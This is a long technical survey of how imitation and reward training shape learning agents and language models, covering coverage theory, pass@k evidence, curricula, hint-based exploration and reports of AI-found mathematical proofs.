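Restarts can also teach an agent to allow for its own mistakes. In an example from Swamy and colleagues, an expert walks along the middle of three rows, and only the bottom row is bad. If the learner tends to slip down one row at the second step, it can learn by trying out whole continuations that it should move to the top row first. An agent trained by behaviour cloning would copy the expert and stay in the middle. But an agent trained only from the expert's states can still go wrong in other states, and Swamy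 and colleagues prove that the loss can again grow with H². They reduce this problem by mixing restarts with ordinary episodes.

| Method | What the data must cover | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The expert's behaviour | A learner that can represent the expert's policy |
| DAgger | States the learner itself reaches | An expert who answers questions |
| Hy-Q | Some good policy, possibly among bad ones | Rewards, low bilinear rank, completeness |
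| Restarts | States that a good policy passes through | A way to put the agent in those states |

The last requirement is often impractical for a real robot. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an alternative, which is to add the expert's runs to the learner's stored experience and label them with high rewards.

### StarCraft and Minecraft

Self-play was enough for Go, but DeepMind used human games for StarCraft II, where players control many units at once and cannot see most of the map. AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games, which placed it above 84% of human players, according to DeepMind's 2019 report. Reinforcement learning against a league of other agents, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitated policy, then raised it above 99.8%. DeepMind also compared versions that used the human data in different ways with a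 version that used none, which was by far the weakest.

OpenAI's Minecraft agent, VPT (2022), learned from online videos, which show the screen but not the player's keystrokes. OpenAI recorded about 2,000 hours of play by paid contractors, including their keystrokes and mouse movements. It trained a network to infer these actions from the screen, then used that network to label 70,000 hours of online video. After behaviour cloning on the labelled videos, reinforcement learning with rewards for intermediate items produced an agent that made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes. The same reinforcement learning starting from random weights earned almost no reward. Dreamer later found diamonds without videos, but it had simplified controls, while VPT used a mouse and keyboard.

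### Small agents that imitate large language models

The demonstrator can also be another program. In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) train randomly initialized networks with 5 to 50 million parameters to copy successful runs by much larger language models, then continue training with PPO. The tasks are Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft; WebShop, a simulated online store; and Alfworld-Dialogue, where the agent has to ask questions about incomplete household instructions.

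| Task | Expert | Best result from imitation alone | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, achievements out of 22 | 12 | 8.7 | 14.3 |
| WebShop, success rate | 70% | 58.0% | 50.0% |
| Alfworld-Dialogue, success rate | 67.9% | 67.2% | 74.4% |

The PPO runs started from agents trained on fewer demonstrations than the best imitators, which may be why the WebShop agent performed worse than those imitators. Further expert supervision during PPO raised the WebShop agent's success rate to 67.2%, helped slightly in Crafter, and made results worse in Alfworld-Dialogue.

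A 12.6-million-parameter version that plays Crafter from the screen went from 8.96 achievements after imitation to 18.48 after 50 million decisions of further training. It reached only 19.19 after a billion decisions. GPT-6 Astra, which was not trained specifically for Crafter, scored 16.90 on a text version of the game under a different test procedure.

The small networks started from random weights, but their demonstrators had learned from human text, so human knowledge reached the networks indirectly. Sorokin and colleagues report no run with PPO alone, so it is impossible to tell how much of the final performance depended on the demonstrations.

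### Going beyond the demonstrator

Imitation needs someone who can already do the task. Nobody can demonstrate a proof that no one has found, or a style of Go stronger than any existing player's. Even where demonstrations exist, the guarantees for behaviour cloning and DAgger only compare the learner with its expert, and a learner that perfectly imitates a mediocre driver will drive no better than that driver.

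Reward can lift this second limit because it measures the result, regardless of who acted. An imitator's actions vary a little, and reward training makes the variations with better results more likely. The demonstrations make this practical by making success common. An agent that copies each key of the password with 95% reliability succeeds in about one episode in 13, which gives PPO plenty of rewards to learn from.

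How likely reward training is to find a better behaviour depends on how close that behaviour is to what the agent already does. Suppose a second password earns ten times as much reward as the demonstrated one. If the two differ in two keys, the 95% reliable imitator types the second by accident about once in 4,700 episodes, and reward training can then reinforce it. If they differ in 25 keys, the imitator types it about once in 10^33 episodes, far less often than an agent that presses keys at random.

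## Why does reinforcement learning of language models start from a pretrained model?

An imitator that gets each key of a password right 95% of the time enters the whole password correctly often enough for reward training to improve it. Similarly, pretraining on human text lets a language model succeed often enough to learn from reward.

Suppose a task takes 200 steps, like a long calculation, and one wrong step ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.99 solves the task in about 13% of attempts. At 0.9 it succeeds about 7 times in 10 billion attempts, and at 0.5 about 6 times in 10^61, which is effectively never. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes does better, but a network with random weights does far worse, because it picks each token almost at random.

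### What a pass or a fail can teach

Rare success also means that each attempt teaches the learner very little. If an attempt passes with probability p, finding out whether it passed gives on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. The maximum is 1 bit, at p = 1/2. The model that succeeds 13% of the time gets 0.57 bits per attempt, and a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts gets about 0.01. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) applies the same formula to k attempts at one prompt, which give k × H(p) bits and so never more than k.

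A written solution contains much more information. A model that gives the solution probability p gains −log₂ p bits from reading it. For the 200-step task at 0.9 per step, that is about 30 bits, compared with 0.00000002 bits from the reward for one attempt. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 has about 3 bits of storage for every token it was trained on. At that rate, 100,000 tokens of text could fill 300,000 bits, while an attempt of the same length with a pass-or-fail reward gives at most one. (The estimate is rough, since it measures what the network could store and not what it learned.)

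*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand updates, and that even ten updates can bring strong gains. This is far faster than the figures above would predict. The essay, which its author labels speculative, suggests that the few bits the reward provides are unusually useful because they depend only on success, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text concerns wording and other details that don't decide whether an answer is right. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* makes a similar argument. The essay also notes that training a model to predict its own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, even though prediction gives a signal at every token.

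Ten bits of relevant information from the reward can pick out one of about a thousand approaches that a model already knows, but they cannot teach it English. According to the essay, reward training therefore works only when the base model is already close to the desired behaviour.

### Searching through the base model's answers

In their paper on base models, Foster and colleagues prove how the numbers of samples and reward queries needed for training depend on the model it starts from. Their learner can sample responses from a language model and query the reward of any response it has sampled. They count samples and reward queries separately, using samples to measure computation because a model has to run to produce each one.

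The learner tries to earn a high average reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The *coverage coefficient* is the largest factor by which the best policy under this penalty, π*, raises the probability of any response y to any prompt x:

C_cov = max π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x)

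If the base model writes the only correct proof once in a million attempts and the best policy nearly always writes it, C_cov is about a million. That is also roughly how many samples it takes to see the proof once. (Coverability, by contrast, describes an environment and not a starting model.)

Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples, and so the running time, must be at least of the order of

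min(C_cov, exp(R_max/β))

where R_max is the largest possible reward. The second term matters for responses so rare that the penalty makes them hardly worth learning. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, it is about 485 million. If the base model writes a response once in 10^12 attempts, even the best policy writes it only about once in 2,000, so a learner that never finds it loses little.

The formal theorem is a little weaker. It sets R_max to 1, has 1/(2β) in the exponent instead of 1/β, and gives this bound when there are at least 1/β³ features. It also doesn't apply to learners that ask for the reward of at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is infeasible for long texts.

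The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good response. The learner can sample from the base model until it finds that response, which takes about C_cov samples. It can also adjust the model's weights and sample from the adjusted model, but the hidden response stays rare unless the adjustment is in almost exactly the right direction, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of features.

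This bound does not apply to reward queries because the learner can examine a response before asking for its score. Each response has d features, and the difference in reward between two responses is a weighted sum of the differences in their features. If a response closely resembles ones that already have scores, its score would add almost no information, so the learner can discard it. In the example, the learner still has to generate a million proofs, but it might send only a small fraction of them to the checker.

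The algorithm SpannerSampling works this way:

1. It samples many pairs of responses from the base model. It asks for their rewards only if the features of the two responses differ in a way that earlier pairs do not cover.
2. It fits the weights of the features to all the scores by regression.
3. It samples more responses from the base model and keeps each with a probability that rises with its predicted reward. It ignores predictions about kinds of difference that the first step did not cover.
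4. It asks for the rewards of the responses it keeps, adds them to its data and returns to step 2.

Ignoring logarithms, SpannerSampling needs about d²R_max²/(β × min(ε, β)) reward queries, however rare the good responses are. The number of samples it needs is about the square of that number multiplied by C_cov × R_max²/β². With d = 100 features, R_max = 1 and β = ε = 0.1, the formulas give a million reward queries and 10^14 × C_cov samples, so the result describes how these requirements grow rather than a practical method. The finished policy also needs up to about C_cov base-model samples for every response it writes, so it still has to search after training.

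Common methods need more reward queries. Online DPO, a standard method for training language models, needs at least on the order of min(C_cov, exp(R_max/β)) of them. Foster and colleagues also showed that, if the randomised exponential-time hypothesis holds, no method that explores only by sampling from the models it trains can be efficient in both reward queries and computation. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* has since disproved that hypothesis, so this result no longer rules out such a method. The coverage theorem does not depend on the hypothesis, because it bounds only the number of samples.

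### Returning to partial answers

The coverage coefficient can grow exponentially with the length of a response. In the 200-step task with a 0.9 chance of the right choice at each step, it is about 1.4 billion, although the best policy raises that chance by a factor of only 1.1. Foster and colleagues show that the number of samples can depend on the per-step factor instead if the learner can return to a partial response and continue from there, even when the reward arrives only at the end. Their guarantee requires the best policy to have a simple form at every step, and a policy with a simple form for whole responses may not meet that requirement.

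*The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) uses a hidden path through a tree of tokens to measure the value of going back to an earlier point. At each point on the path, the base model slightly favours the next correct token. After a mistake, all tokens are equally likely, so the model gives no further guidance.

Suppose a path has 50 steps with ten possible tokens at each, and the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and each of the others about 0.056. A learner that starts every sample from the beginning needs about 190 trillion samples to identify which of two tokens ends the path with a success rate of two thirds. Seeing the model's full probabilities along each sampled response does not help, because hardly any sample follows the path far enough. A learner that can return to partial responses samples the first token 93 times, keeps the most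 common one, and repeats this for each later token. It finds the whole path with 95% reliability in 4,650 samples.

Rege then adds an outcome reward to a similar problem. A learner with access to partial responses needs only one reward query to find the best policy. Without that access, a learner limited to a fixed number of reward queries needs exponentially many samples. The advantage depends on the base model's probabilities already indicating most of the correct steps. It also requires resets, which are possible in text generation but not in many real tasks.

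### The base-model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses an algorithm closer to ordinary practice, which makes a response more likely whenever it earns a reward. Each prompt has exactly one correct response of N tokens, with k options for each token. A margin γ describes how clearly the best weights separate the right token from the wrong ones.

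If the base model assigns probability α to the correct response, about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward queries are enough to raise that probability to 1 − ε. This number of queries is practical when α is one in a thousand. When α is hardly better than k^(−N), the probability of guessing the response at random, the prompt is off the base model's *support*, and improving the answer may take exponentially many queries.

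The average error after training therefore depends on how many prompts are off support. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu measure this with the *likelihood quantile* Q(ε), the value that α is at or below for a fraction ε of prompts. Suppose α is 1% for 95% of prompts and 10^(−30) for the other 5%. Then Q(0.1) is 1%, and reaching a 10% error rate takes on the order of 100/γ² reward queries. But Q(0.01) is 10^(−30), so reaching a 1% error rate takes on the order of 10^30/γ² queries, or k^N/γ² if that is smaller.

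They prove that in the worst case no algorithm with outcome rewards can do much better. Improving the pretraining method does not avoid the problem. With fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples, any method can do no better than guessing on a fraction ε of prompts. With many more examples than that, supervised training alone reaches an error rate of about ε, leaving little for reward training to add.

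With a process reward, which lets the learner check after every token whether the response is still correct, the number of queries needed no longer grows exponentially with the length of the response. For N tokens with k options each, the learner needs at most about (Nk + 1/ε)/γ² queries. With 128 tokens and 32 options, Nk is 4,096, while k^N is about 5 × 10^192. In a simulation of this size, four of the 32 groups of prompts started with a probability of a correct response below 10^(−12). With outcome rewards, those probabilities stayed effectively zero through 4,000 updates of 1,024 attempts each, but they rose with process rewards.

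As with the password, the checker reveals the answer one token at a time. The theorem assumes that the checker is always right, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn such a reward. Real checkers usually provide less information. For example, a proof checker can confirm that each step is valid, but not that it leads towards the statement being proved.

Both theories assume linear models, which amounts to freezing every layer of the network except the last. The lower bounds still apply to any learner that has to handle all such cases, but the positive guarantees don't automatically extend to training a whole network, which could develop new features. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that training after pretraining behaves roughly as if the features were fixed. Where that holds, pretraining supplies the features as well as the starting probabilities. The assumption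 of a single correct response is also pessimistic for tasks like writing an essay, where many responses are acceptable.

Pretraining trains a model only to predict the next token. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that this also improves coverage, and that coverage generalises to new data faster than average prediction error does. A model's prediction error can therefore be a poor guide to how well reward training will work.

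### How high must the starting probability be?

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied coverage to test its effect. They rewarded models for producing one film quote, about life and a box of chocolates. Some models started unmodified, and others first received extra training on the quote.

| Model | Unmodified, before | Unmodified, after | Trained on the quote, before | Trained on the quote, after |
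|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

"Before" and "after" refer to reinforcement learning that rewards only the complete quote. The unmodified Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for 40 updates and then learned the quote almost perfectly. Clay and colleagues call Qwen3-1.7B a complete failure, although its success rate rose about twentyfold, which looks more like slow learning than no learning. The largest model never produced the quote, so it did no better than the smallest. A third version of each model, which the researchers had trained to avoid the quote, also started and finished at 0%.

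The comparison within each row is the most convincing part, since the network is the same and only its starting probability differs. But it does not establish a general threshold. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3.92% on a competition mathematics problem, slightly higher than Qwen2-7B on the quote, and reached only 10.2%. (Each figure is based on 128 answers, of which about 5 and 13 were correct.) The starting probability needed presumably depends on the task, the number of attempts per update and the length of training.

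Partial credit raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate to nearly 50% when the reward counted the characters that matched the quote, allowing for insertions and deletions. On the mathematics problem, another language model gave credit for five intermediate results from a known solution, and the success rate rose to 92.2%. A version trained to avoid the correct answer learned to collect some of these intermediate rewards but stayed at 0%. Clay and colleagues conclude that accurate, detailed rewards can teach behaviour that is extremely unlikely at first. But their successes started from about 0.5% and 4%, and the researchers could write these rewards only because they already had the answers.

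### When every attempt fails

Many reinforcement learning methods compare several attempts at the same problem and make the better-than-average ones more likely. If every attempt fails, none is better than average and the model doesn't change. With five attempts per problem and a success rate of one in a thousand, all five fail on 99.5% of problems.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a task that their base model never solved. The model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped network, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and has to write out the path from the centre to the end of a given branch. The researchers tried four methods:

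- Dr. GRPO, which compares each attempt with the average of five.
- VinePPO, which scores an intermediate step by completing the answer several times from before and after it.
- Progress Rewards, which does the same but lets a different model complete the answers.
- Best-of-N-aware training, which encourages varied attempts so that at least one succeeds.

All four stayed at zero. VinePPO and Progress Rewards score individual steps, as process rewards do, but they calculate those scores by counting successful completions, and there were none. Prakash and Buvanesh then gave Progress Rewards a helper model that could solve 65% or 85% of the networks. About half of the steps now received useful scores, but the model being trained often ended up repeating characters, perhaps because the helper worked too differently from it.

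Adding easier problems to the training data was enough to solve this, without changing the learning algorithm. When half of the training networks had five branches of five nodes, the model trained with Dr. GRPO learned the easier ones first and eventually the original task. The easier problems had to teach the right skill, though. When the easier networks had only two branches, the model learned to check two and stop, and when their branches had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without searching. Neither kind helped on the large networks, but a mixture of all the sizes did.

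Prakash and Buvanesh used one 1.5-billion-parameter model on one kind of puzzle, for which a program can generate problems of any size. The method needs no demonstrations or partial credit, but it needs related problems of varying difficulty, including some easy enough for the model to solve. For a famous conjecture or an unfamiliar business negotiation, it may be unclear what the easier versions are.

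### Does pretraining teach exploration?

Pretraining could help by making good answers common enough that the model needs little exploration, or by teaching the model how to explore when good answers are rare. The experiments with quotes and networks are evidence for the first explanation. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that reward training of language models has largely avoided exploration so far. When a base model lacks some behaviour, developers add examples of it in *mid-training*, an extra stage of prediction training before reinforcement learning. They may also include examples of people exploring, hoping the model learns the general skill.

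Training on reward can reduce exploration. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) show in *Entropy-preserving reinforcement learning* that many policy-gradient algorithms make a model's attempts less varied as training proceeds. An answer that was rare at the start may then become even rarer before the model samples it.

ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration more directly. It consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all the games, but the leading models scored under 1%. Those models had been trained on an enormous amount of human text and could solve hard problems in mathematics and programming, but their broad knowledge evidently did not make them good at exploring unfamiliar games.

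By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Language models can now explore small unfamiliar environments well, but we can't tell from the scores whether that ability came from pretraining, mid-training or reinforcement learning on interactive tasks. DeepMind's AdA learned to experiment from reward, without any human text, but only inside one simulated world. To isolate what pretraining contributes, researchers would have to compare models with the same later training but different pretraining, on games unlike anything in either.

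## Can reward training take a model beyond what it could already do?

Reward training can raise a language model's test score by enabling it to solve new problems or by making it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes. If reward training only improves reliability, the base model's abilities limit what the training can achieve.

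### What pass@k measures

Most of the evidence uses *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while a larger k also gives credit for problems that the model solves only occasionally. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts.

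Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a test has only two problems, A and B:

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After reward training | 95% | 0.1% | 48% | 61% |

The trained model is four times as accurate on a single attempt, but it has almost stopped solving problem B. With nine or more attempts, the base model scores higher.

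A large k also makes it harder to tell ability from guessing. The answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts 23% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. A program that has to pass many tests is much harder to guess. But language models give almost every token some probability, so with an astronomical number of attempts any of them would write any program or proof.

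Repeated failure also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate that a model could fail 256 times in a row and still plausibly have a success rate of just over 1%. There is no sharp line between what a model can and cannot do, so it is more useful to ask whether training produces reliable success on problems that would be impractical to solve by sampling from the base model.

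### The case that training sharpens existing skills

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. The mathematics tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a LLaMA model with 8 billion, using six sets of problems that ranged from school exercises to competitions. Other tests covered programming and mathematical questions about images.

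The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. The other two areas showed the same pattern. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

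Guessing doesn't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to school problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six, but six problems are too few to show much. The programming results are more persuasive, because a wrong program rarely passes every test.

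Yue and colleagues conclude that reward training makes the model choose good lines of reasoning more often but does not add new ones. The trained model does worse at large k partly because its attempts are less varied, but it still fell behind when the researchers made its sampling random enough to match the base model's variety. A model trained on solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, did better than its base model at every k tested, so the demonstrations apparently taught it something that reward training had not.

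These experiments used public models of modest size that answered each question in a single turn. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake its base model, and suggest that interaction over several turns might produce more novel experience.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, always choosing its most likely next token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29. This is weak evidence of a ceiling, because the base model already solved these problems in 23.5% of single attempts and they were therefore unlikely to be out of its reach.

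A second experiment shows that some improvements come largely from formatting. Du and colleagues identified activity patterns that training had strengthened inside a similar model. Most concerned layout, such as line breaks and the markers around a final answer. When the researchers added these patterns to the untrained model, the share of answers that were both correct and properly marked rose from 5% to 19%, slightly above the 17.5% after reward training. The untrained model had often reached the correct answer without presenting it in the required form. Another 2,000 training steps did improve the model's mathematics, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30% to 41%.

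### A skill that started from zero

ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reward training, reached a more optimistic conclusion. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, cite it as evidence that training can extend a model's abilities on two-dimensional letter puzzles, where the base model does poorly. They add that such evidence often comes from large, mixed collections of training problems, which makes it hard to tell how a model acquired a new skill.

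For a cleaner test, Sun and colleagues wanted a task no model could have seen during pretraining. They started from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

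Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, scored 0% on these puzzles at pass@128. Over the 100 test puzzles, that would be 12,800 failures, which puts the average success rate below about 1 in 4,000. Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Sun and colleagues then trained the model in two stages:

1. For roughly the first 100 updates, the reward was the fraction of test tapes that the factory handled correctly.
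2. After that, the reward was 1 if the factory handled every tape correctly and 0 otherwise.

In the first stage, the model learned to build partly correct factories, but fewer than 1% of its attempts passed every test. More training with partial credit did not help, perhaps because a factory can pass some tests even when its basic design is wrong. For example, a factory that accepts every robot passes all the tests in which the robot should be accepted.

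In the second stage, the success rate stayed below 1% for another 450 updates. Each update used 768 attempts, so even a 0.1% success rate would have given the model at least one success to learn from in about half the updates. The success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a sudden improvement after a long plateau *grokking*.

The first stage gave partial credit. Neither stage included worked solutions, though the instructions explained the programming language and gave a short example. Unlike the partial credit in the experiments by Clay and colleagues, this reward didn't require anyone to know the answer, because it is easy to check whether a tape contains a pattern, and the person who writes that check may not know how to build the factory. The result is therefore good evidence that reward can teach a pretrained model a skill that sampling would almost never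 produce, provided that near misses score better than complete failures.

The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never built a fully correct factory. Easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they taught a related skill. Practice on other kinds of pattern matching led to success on the original puzzles, while equally difficult practice on comparing numbers did not.

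Sun and colleagues also tested how far a new skill transfers. They trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with separate exercises on features such as gravity and moving containers. After training, it solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two of these features, compared with almost none before. It solved fewer than 10% of the most difficult versions of the exercises, and still almost none of the problems that required a different kind of insight, such as finding starting conditions under which the motion repeats perfectly.

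### What helps when every attempt fails

A programming task can give partial credit through its tests, but a competition mathematics problem usually has only a final answer to check. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, January 2026) studied mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 long attempts.

They first tried several standard ways to encourage exploration:

- An *entropy bonus* rewards the model for being less certain about its next token. The model became more and more random, and the share of hard problems it could solve was no higher than with ordinary training.
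- Looser limits on each update let the model learn more from a rare success. This also increased randomness without solving more problems.
- A pass@k reward gives credit when at least one of several attempts succeeds. It made results worse, since it still gives nothing when all attempts fail.

These methods vary the wording of an attempt much as ε-greedy exploration varies an agent's actions. None of them tracks which mathematical ideas the model has already tried, so their failure is weak evidence about directed exploration.

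POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration) gives the model the beginning of a human solution and has it continue from there. For each problem, Qu and colleagues look for the shortest opening that lets the model succeed at least once. They then train on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings. They reward the model for its own continuation and never train it to reproduce the human text.

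| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard problems with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| The same mixture with hints | 14.0% | 36.4% |
| Imitation of complete human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |

The first row shows that the model's success rate on these problems was low but not zero, so ordinary reward training could eventually find a success to reinforce. This training accounts for most of the gain in pass@1. Hints matter much more when the training set also contains many easy problems. Without hints, the model's progress on the easy problems hinders its progress on the hard ones, an effect called *ray interference*. This seems to contradict Prakash and Buvanesh, whose model needed easier problems to learn at all. The difference may be how closely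 the problems are related, because in a small experiment by Qu and colleagues, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning far more than a related one.

The results in the table are for the training problems, so the model may have memorised some answers. Adding hints to the mixed training raised pass@1 from 37.0% to 40.5% on new problems from HMMT, a difficult student competition, but made almost no difference on AIME.

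Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with hints still helps when the hints are gone because the model often restates and rechecks the opening it was given, and so learns to succeed from points it could reach by itself. When they told it not to repeat any of the hint, it solved more problems with hints and did worse without them, as this explanation predicts. The method resembles restarting an agent partway along a demonstration, except that the model also has to learn to reach that point by itself.

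Cai and colleagues use a small amount of direct teaching instead. In each of three rounds, they sample up to 256 answers per training problem from the model to find the problems it rarely or never solves. A stronger model writes worked solutions for 20 to 43 of these problems. The model being trained learns to imitate these solutions, then goes through ordinary reward training on a wider set of problems. Over the three rounds, each model saw only 60 to 103 worked solutions.

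The new method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points across five models and three sets of test problems, while reward training without the teacher lowered it by 0.5. It solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had failed to solve in 256 attempts. It left 350 problems unsolved, including 38 that the base models had solved.

There are reasons for caution about the size of the gain. It is unclear how much the reward added, because Cai and colleagues report no version that received the worked solutions without reward training. Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B solved no AIME 2025 problems at pass@1 and 12.2% at pass@256, whereas Qu and colleagues measured 48% at pass@1 for a smaller model from the same family. A length limit may have cut off many answers, in which case the model may partly have learned to finish in time. The average for ordinary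 training also combines very different results, from a loss of 18 points on one test to a gain of 24 on another.

### How short problems can lead to long ones

Two theoretical papers from 2026 explain when a model benefits from choosing its own practice problems. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a fixed collection of problems and a checker for final answers. The base model must give the correct solution to each problem a probability of at least 1/C, so C measures its coverage.

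The simple method samples about C solutions to every problem, keeps the correct ones and trains on them. To reach an error rate of ε, it needs about dC/ε samples, where d measures how complicated the set of candidate models is. The improved method works in rounds. It checks which problems the models trained so far get wrong, samples new solutions mainly for those, and trains another model on them. At the end, the models vote on each answer. Because each round needs new solutions to only about d problems, the total falls to about

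dC + d/ε

With d = 100, C = 1,000 and ε = 1%, this is 110,000 samples instead of 10 million, ignoring logarithms. Poor coverage now requires a one-time set of extra samples, whose number barely depends on the required accuracy. But the method still abandons problems that the base model almost never solves, so it reduces the number of samples needed without extending coverage.

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how coverage can grow. The model has to follow a computation in which a fixed rule updates a state at every step. For example, it might have to track the order of a deck of cards through 1,000 moves, each of which rearranges the deck in one of several fixed ways. If the base model gets ten moves in a row right half the time, it gets all 100 blocks of ten right about once in 10^30 attempts, so rewarding only the final order would be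 useless.

Now suppose a checker can confirm the order of the deck at any point. The model can then practise on blocks of ten moves, where about half its attempts succeed. Once its error rate on a block is at most 1 in 400, it can chain a hundred blocks together, starting each from the result of the last. The chance of an error in any of them is at most 100/400, so the model solves the whole problem at least 75% of the time. Its coverage of the full task rises from exponentially small to a constant, and further training is no harder than if it had started with good coverage.

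In the bound that Rajaraman and colleagues prove, the number of blocks multiplies part of the cost instead of appearing in an exponent. The proof relies on several properties of the task:

- The current state contains everything needed for the next step, so that each block is a complete problem by itself.
- The same rule applies at every step, and chance plays no part in it.
- The base model has a reasonable chance of solving a short block from every possible starting state.
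- The checker can test intermediate states as well as the final one.

The last condition makes this feedback much more informative than an ordinary outcome reward. In the 50-key password tree, a checker that confirmed each block of five keys would reduce the search to at most 32 tries per block, or 320 in total.

Mathematical research only partly fits this picture. A proof checker can confirm an intermediate result, or lemma, and later steps can use it without repeating its proof. But someone has to think of a useful lemma first. The card problem doesn't require this, because any ten consecutive moves form a block.

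### What the new mathematical proofs show

In 2026, AI systems proved many results that no person had managed to prove. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong forum, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

These systems could not have copied the solutions from human data, because the data contained none. At least one answer also contradicted many researchers, who had thought the exponent of matrix multiplication would be 2. OpenAI released a proof in November that it is 9/4, as Maier (November 2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

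Making and checking an enormous number of guesses seems unlikely to explain the systems' results. This method would work best for problems that a single counterexample can settle, because a long proof is very hard to find by blind guessing. But djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

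The proofs are therefore strong evidence that AI can go beyond human data, but weaker evidence about what reward training contributed. Anthropic disclosed that people contributed little to its 3-SAT algorithm. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published what the models behind these results trained on, how much reinforcement learning they received, or how often their base models could solve the same problems. Without this information, it is impossible to divide the credit between pretraining, reward training and the computation spent on each problem.

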